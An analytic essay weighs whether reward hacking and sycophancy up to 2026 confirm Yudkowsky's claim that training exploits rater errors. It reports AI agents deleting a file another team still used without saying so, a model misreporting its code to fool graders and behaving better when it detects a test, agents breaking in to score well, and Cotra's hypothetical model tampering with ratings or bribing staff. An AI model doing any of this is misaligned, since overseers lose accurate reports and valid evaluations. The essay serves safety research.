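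Inoculation doesn't address most of item 20, because the grader still makes the error and the model still learns to exploit it. It does change how the model generalizes from the exploit, which matters for whether small cheats lead to more dangerous behavior.

### Helping raters see more

Raters make fewer errors when they have better evidence, as they did with the white lines in the 2017 robot experiment. For code, an AI critic can provide that evidence by pointing out possible bugs before a person gives a rating.

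McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested such critics in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had people insert bugs into code and trained a model to write critiques identifying them. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, rather than inserted ones, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

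Those overlooked errors directly illustrate the first part of item 20, and finding them shows that developers can correct some. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. The critic had itself learned from human ratings, so it could in principle learn to write critiques that merely sound convincing.

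Checklists can also help human raters. People comparing AI-made web pages tend to favour ones that look impressive but don't work. According to *The Verification Horizon*, a well-designed checklist reduced this tendency and made raters agree with each other more often.

The Qwen team then gave similar checklists, averaging about 26 items per task, to language models acting as judges. The judges' rankings of eight AI models closely matched human rankings (correlations of 0.81 to 0.91), but when comparing two individual pages, they agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. Ties may account for part of the disagreement, but training rewards individual outputs, so a judge that gets the overall ranking right can still give many wrong rewards.

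These judges saw only code and screenshots, and models trained against such judges learned to write longer and longer code. The team replaced them with a judge that watched recordings of a browser clicking through each page. Scores on held-out tasks rose further and the code stopped growing. Separately, the team had a model write four versions of each page and trained it on those the new judge rated best, which raised its score in human evaluation from 78 to 84.

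AI reviewers need checking too. METR (2025) had started using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations, but had no reliable set of examples to test them on. It therefore built MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that people had reviewed and labelled, with honest runs for comparison. Researchers can use such a collection to measure how often a reviewer misses the kinds of cheating that people recognised, but not how often it misses tricks that also fooled the people who labelled the transcripts.

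### Why checking gets harder

*The Verification Horizon* argues that checking a program is becoming harder than writing one, contrary to what programmers usually assume, because coding agents can now produce complex programs faster than anyone can reliably check them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly concludes that verification is often a bigger obstacle than capability.

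The Qwen team wants a grader that can run at the scale training requires, measures what the user really wants, and stays reliable when a model is trained to score highly on it. Existing graders usually meet two of these three requirements. Automated tests scale well and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Language models can judge more of it at scale, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Human experts judge quality well and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

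Part of the problem would remain even if agents stopped improving. People often can't say exactly what they want until they see a result that violates it, so nobody can write a complete set of tests in advance. Optimisation makes the omissions more harmful, since a more capable agent finds more of them.

The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their graders. Its experiments support this for the graders it studied but can't establish it for every possible grader. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no general procedure can decide every interesting property of every program. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the theorem applies equally to programs written by people, and developers can require an agent to write programs that are easy to check.

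If the team is right, the outcome depends on whether graders improve as fast as the models they score. The team's own monitor kept up with the model over one training run. Rogero, writing for MIRI, judges that no existing remedy is robust to rapidly growing capabilities, and that preventing every form of cheating is usually not feasible.

### The lowest cheating rates so far

The best evidence that developers can control reward hacking comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

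Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Faisal also gives results for several models that Gray Swan's summary page doesn't list:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
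|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's. But the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

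These results count against any claim that heavy reinforcement learning must produce agents that cheat often. They also suggest that individual companies have improved, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5 on the same scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 models all scored below 20%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper ones, so the change of generation may not explain the whole difference.

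The tracker can't show which remedy worked, because it measures finished models. Its 25 scenarios also cover only a small sample of what agents do. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Better conduct or better recognition of tests?

A model's measured cheating rate can fall because it cheats less everywhere, or because it recognises more of the tests as tests and cheats less in those. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of the tests it recognises and 50% of those it doesn't. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured rate is 42%. If a later version recognises nine-tenths of them, the measured rate falls to 14%, although the model is just as likely as before to cheat when it doesn't recognise a situation as a test.

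A November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2 gave some reason to worry about this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt the model into cheating. In one version, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
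|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even when the prompt didn't mention a test, which is some evidence of better conduct. But adding a line that mentioned a test removed most of Fable 5.2's remaining cheating, while the same line had little effect on Fable 5.1.

The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it "very tentative". Because such measurements are expensive, the comparison uses a single environment and a single added line, chosen as the most "telling" of the changes tried in an earlier post. The author also withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model paranoid. Besides revealing a test, the added line could hint to a model that its conduct matters as well as the result, and the model might respond to that hint much as Kouremetis's models responded to explicit rules. A model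 that takes more care after reading the line may therefore have been hiding bad habits, or may have learned from the line what the task requires.

The false statements are harder to explain as honest mistakes. On the author's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. When skimming the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the author, who was looking for cheating, at first believed Fable's explanations and thought the grader was wrong. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the model had misreported numbers used in its code in ways that changed what the solution did. Fable 5.2 also exploited an unintended flaw in a public benchmark task. The author's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and that the large improvement was limited to more recognisable kinds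 of cheating.

Models are recognizing tests more often. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

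Anthropic looks for this awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released alongside Fable 5.2, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

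The rise from 32% to 36% looks too small to explain why Opus 5.5 cheated so much less than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Anthropic's audits and Gray Swan's scenarios are different tests, and a model may recognise one more easily than the other.

A measure of evaluation invariance, cheema's term for how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested, would separate the two explanations. Researchers could give a model many pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they show signs of a test, and compare the cheating rates. Removing such signs would be better than adding a sentence about benchmarks, because the sentence may also change what the model thinks the task requires. Anthropic and other developers could also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether cheating rises.

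How hacks are detected also matters, because a misleading explanation can fool a reviewer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use software can detect automatically, whatever the model says about its solution. A capable model may still recognise a planted loophole as a trap. Real flaws in ordinary tasks look less suspicious, but they are harder to count.

Records of real use avoid the problem of staged tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classed 217 of them as reward hacking and 328 as sycophancy, and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe. The complaints are unverified, and no rate can be calculated from them because the number of uneventful sessions is unknown. The monthly figures stop in June 2026, before the models with the lowest scores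 were released.

Transluce's method of sampling whole sessions would show how often models cheat. Researchers could apply it to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and to earlier models doing similar work. If the newer models cheated less by as large a margin as on Gray Swan's benchmark, that would be strong evidence that their behavior has improved. If cheating had fallen on the benchmark but not in the sessions, a likely explanation would be that the models recognize when they are being tested.

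## Did the 2022 claim predict this better than milder views did?

Sycophancy and reward hacking support item 20 over a milder view only if people who held the milder view expected them less. Many of Yudkowsky's critics did expect them, and several researchers had described the problem before he published his list.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot might disable its own vision, cover the mess with something it can't see through, or hide from people who would tell it about new messes. Two of those colleagues later studied such failures in real systems, Paul Christiano in the 2017 work with the robot gripper and John Schulman in OpenAI's 2022 study of over-optimised reward models.

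Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, came closer to item 20 in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published in September 2021, nine months before the list. She compares developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. "Saints" would look after the child's real interests, "sycophants" would do whatever pleased the child in the short term, and "schemers" would have plans of their own. The child can't reliably tell them apart because all three can do well in an interview. This analogy covers the error and exploitation parts of item 20.

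Cotra took the idea further in the appendices to her 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a model called Alex that might show its raters a fake instruction to click thumbs-up "as part of an attention check", change the software so that it records a thumbs-down as a thumbs-up, or bribe an employee. She was unsure whether Alex would do these things in a laboratory, and considered them more speculative than "softer ways of playing to human biases". She was therefore more confident about the kind of failure in item 20 than about the tampering in item 18.

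In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano credits much the same idea to a December 2021 report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center. In his version, a model that learns to predict human judgements or maximise human scores eventually learns people's errors rather than the intended behaviour. He adds a step that item 20 lacks. Even if the raters made no errors in the training data, a capable AI would already contain a good model of how people think, and reusing it might be the easiest way to predict their ratings. The AI would then copy human errors in new situations where people do make them.

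In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky had already described an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them, so he didn't necessarily borrow the idea. If his critics learned it from him, he deserves credit for that, but its success still can't show that his more pessimistic conclusions are right.

### What eight DeepMind researchers thought

In August 2022, DeepMind's alignment team published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight members gave their opinions on every item in Yudkowsky's list. One researcher mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, because "a major hope" is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model couldn't easily exploit the systematic errors the overseers would still make. Another accepted item 20 as worded but was unsure whether developers could build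 enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.

The survey may overstate agreement with the full argument. Its summary of item 20 covers only the claim that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, and some of the researchers judged the summaries rather than the original text. Someone could agree with that summary without believing that training exploits those errors, let alone that the result is lethal. The team noticed a similar problem across the whole list, where people often accepted a statement but disagreed about how much risk it implied, and concluded that it should have asked for two separate scores.

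Still, the survey is good evidence that the part of the claim about rater errors was not controversial among specialists. Item 18, on the lack of a reliable ground truth for rewards, was among the items with the most agreement.

### What the milder views implied

Christiano's view is mild only by comparison. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. He also doubts that anyone could build a reward function they would be happy for "an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible", so he agrees with much of item 20.

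He disagrees mainly about what developers can do. He is most hopeful about training in which the reward function gets smarter alongside the agent. He also expects researchers to learn a lot from failures in weaker systems, though he accepts that they must get alignment right on the first critical try. Someone with this view in 2022 would have expected models to exploit flawed feedback and better graders to reduce the problem, and both have happened.

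The evidence is more mixed for his claim that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. AI critics have helped raters find bugs they had missed, but the Qwen team now finds that checking a coding agent's work can be harder than producing it.

In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc compares the two men's essays with four years of progress and finds that Christiano's predictions held up better. For example, Christiano expected developers to train AI systems on smaller tasks with short feedback loops and then combine those abilities in large projects. Someone replying to the review considers the gap between the two men's records fairly small and suggests that Christiano lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

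lc's main complaint is that the surviving parts of Yudkowsky's view are too vague to "differentiate him from people with less pessimistic views". That is a fair description of item 20. Its mechanism was specific enough to test, but Christiano shared it. The lethal conclusion is Yudkowsky's own, at least at his level of confidence, but it concerns a system that perfectly maximises its ratings, and nobody has built one.

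Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has a more detailed view of what flawed feedback teaches. He discussed it with Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025 and released in June 2026. Shah agrees that developers could easily train models to be deceptive by accident, and says this may even be likely. But he expects developers to run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so a model should learn to get a high score within that time, by cheating if necessary. Taking over the world would make sense only for a model with much longer-term and more ambitious goals.

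Shah accepts that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and knows of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't think we should expect it by default.

The Hugging Face attack seven months later fits Shah's forecast fairly well, because the agents broke in mainly to do well on a test. Anthropic's finding that learning to reward hack also led models to sabotage safety research fits less well, because the misconduct spread far beyond the cheating that had earned reward. His argument also gets weaker as developers train agents on longer tasks.

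Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic. Their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's critical reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. They argue that developers can directly change the inside of an AI, whereas people can influence one another only from outside, with rewards and punishments. A person can hide a desire for years, but training adjusts whatever parts of a network contributed to a poor score, so a hidden motive that affected the score would tend to disappear.

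If they are right, feedback training is powerful, but that isn't enough to answer item 20. When a rater approves an invented quotation, training strengthens whatever produced the quotation as efficiently as it would strengthen honesty. Their argument addresses the worry that a model will develop goals unrelated to its training better than it addresses the worry that the training rewards the wrong thing.

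Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, objects on different grounds in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. He writes that "you die if you get it wrong", so you can't "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again". This is the old disagreement about whether alignment has to work on the first critical try. OpenAI got to try again after the GPT-4o update, as developers have after every failure so far, so the record of sycophancy and reward hacking doesn't test Soares's claim.

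### How far should the evidence move someone?

Bayes' rule calculates this by multiplying the odds of a view by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the view is true divided by its probability if the rival view is true.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance to the lethal view, meaning all four parts of item 20, and 75% to a milder view that accepts the first three parts but expects developers to keep the problem under control. The evidence is that chatbots flatter people, some models fool their raters, and coding agents cheat. Suppose this evidence had a probability of 0.95 if the lethal view is true and 0.85 if the milder view is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so the odds of the lethal view rise from 1:3 to about 1.12:3, and its probability rises from 25% to about 27%.

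| Probability of the evidence on the lethal view | Probability on the rival view | Credence in the lethal view, starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 23% |

The evidence counts much more strongly against a rival who gave it a probability of only 0.2. Someone might have reached that view by extrapolating from how well neural networks learn from bad data. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when there are twenty random labels for every correct one. The random labels average two per digit, so the correct digit gets about three labels and each of the others about two. This might have suggested that raters' mistakes would only make a model slightly worse, but raters' errors, unlike random labels, can all favour the same answer.

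Assigning this view to Belrose and Pope would be unfair. When they published their essay, Anthropic's researchers had already shown that assistants trained on human feedback flatter their users, so Belrose and Pope had no need to predict it. Their estimate of a 1% chance of extinction is also compatible with any amount of flattery.

Most people who have thought about the question should consider at least three views together. Suppose someone starts with 25% on the lethal view, 60% on the milder view and 15% on the view that rater errors hardly matter. With the same probabilities for the evidence, these become 30.5%, 65.6% and 3.9%. The probability of the dismissive view falls by about three quarters, and the milder view gains slightly more percentage points than the lethal one. Someone who was dismissive in 2022 should therefore be more worried now, but need not be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

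There is a case for the last row of the table, because early, visible failures may be slightly more probable on the milder view. In item 13 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence will not naturally appear in weaker, safe systems. Christiano expected researchers to be able to study such problems early, and one of the DeepMind researchers wrote that "we'll get demos of problems". Early failures don't contradict Yudkowsky, since he wrote "many" and not "all", but they are not the pattern he emphasised.

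After the first few examples, further cases of models exploiting graders do little to favor Yudkowsky's view over the milder one. Ten findings with a likelihood ratio of 1.12 each would raise a probability of 25% to about 50%, but only if each finding stayed equally informative once the others were known. Someone with the milder view who has seen models exploit a few graders will expect the next example about as strongly as Yudkowsky does, so its likelihood ratio will be close to 1. Separating the two views requires evidence on a question where their predictions still differ, such as whether fixes continue to work as models become more capable.

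### Sycophancy in the 2025 book's supplement

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the book's online supplement from that August, they discuss press reports of chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. In one case, Allan Brooks came out of a delusion partly by asking a second chatbot, which immediately identified the first one's claims as baseless. *New York Times* journalists tested the second chatbot and found that it could also encourage delusions.

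Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that small social harms now imply larger ones later. They stress that the chatbots can explain why it is wrong to flatter someone who is losing touch with reality, yet do it anyway. They compare this to a man named John who agrees that such flattery is harmful but still flatters his vulnerable friends. They argue that nobody should give John enormous power, however helpful he is to everyone else.

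This is a reasonable argument against trusting today's models with great power, but Christiano and Shah could accept it too. The argument doesn't show that a more capable model would kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that ChatGPT isn't strategic about causing psychosis. For example, it doesn't persuade a wealthy user to pay vulnerable people to talk to it.

They trace the problem to the principle that "you don't get what you train for". According to the supplement, a model ends up with strange drives only loosely connected to its training target. Item 20 is a different claim, that training on flawed ratings produces what the raters rewarded, including their errors. If users' clicks made GPT-4o more sycophantic, OpenAI got roughly what it trained for, and the mistake was in the target.

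If rater error were the only cause, correcting the ratings would remove the flattery, but if strange drives also contribute, odd behaviour would remain or return in another form even with perfect ratings. Some open models were already sycophantic before preference training, which shows that rater error isn't the only cause. But this is weak support for strange drives, since those models may have imitated agreeable text.

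In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also treat the persistence of sycophancy as evidence, because OpenAI had spent months trying to stop it. But they "would not be surprised to see the issue mostly solved eventually", since a patch could hide sycophancy without removing its cause.

If continued sycophancy is evidence for the lethal view, a fix must be evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that continued sycophancy had a probability of 0.8 on the lethal view and 0.5 on the milder one. Continued sycophancy would then raise a 25% credence in the lethal view to 35%, and a fix would lower it to 12%. If a fix is equally probable on both views, neither a fix nor its absence is evidence for either.

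OpenAI later reported, in a passage quoted in the supplement's own notes, that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5 on prompts designed to provoke them. If the earlier failures count as evidence for the lethal view, this improvement should count against it, at least a little.

### Has either side moved the goalposts?

Critics of Yudkowsky can complain that he and his supporters collect evidence for the first three parts of item 20 and then claim that it confirms the fourth. Shah's related complaint is that Yudkowsky's arguments are hard to engage with because, when Shah disputes one part, another seems to replace it. Shah accepts the arguments as reasons to think misaligned goals are plausible, but doesn't see why Yudkowsky concludes they are "extremely likely".

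The written record partly clears Yudkowsky of changing his position. Item 12 of MIRI's version of the list says problems "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch", so he didn't invent that reply after developers had some success. But his prediction may still be hard to test. If success with weaker models counts for little, as item 14 implies, then failures in those models can't count for much either.

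Shah applies a similar standard to his own side. He says the good behaviour of current models does little to reassure him, because he was always worried about systems whose reasoning people can't follow.

The opposite complaint is that people call each failure mundane only after it has happened. This applies best to the commentators who said after the Hugging Face attack that the model had merely learned from hacker stories. If they had expected a model trained on such stories to break into a company, they could have said so beforehand. The complaint doesn't apply to Christiano or the DeepMind researchers, who accepted in 2022 that raters make errors that models can learn or exploit, or to Shah, who described his expectations before the attack.

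"Mundane" can also describe a failure's cause without implying that its consequences will be small. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mainly blames current models' misconduct on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks, and reports that character training and inoculation prompting haven't solved the problem in practice. This ordinary explanation is very close to item 20, and he also accepts a conditional version of that item's conclusion, since he expects catastrophe if nobody solves the problem.

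Shah's version of "mundane" is more useful because it limits in advance what counts as mundane. He expects a model trained on week-long tasks to cheat in order to do well within about a week. If such a model instead worked steadily towards an aim that outlasted its tasks, anyone who still called the failure mundane would be changing the definition to fit the result.
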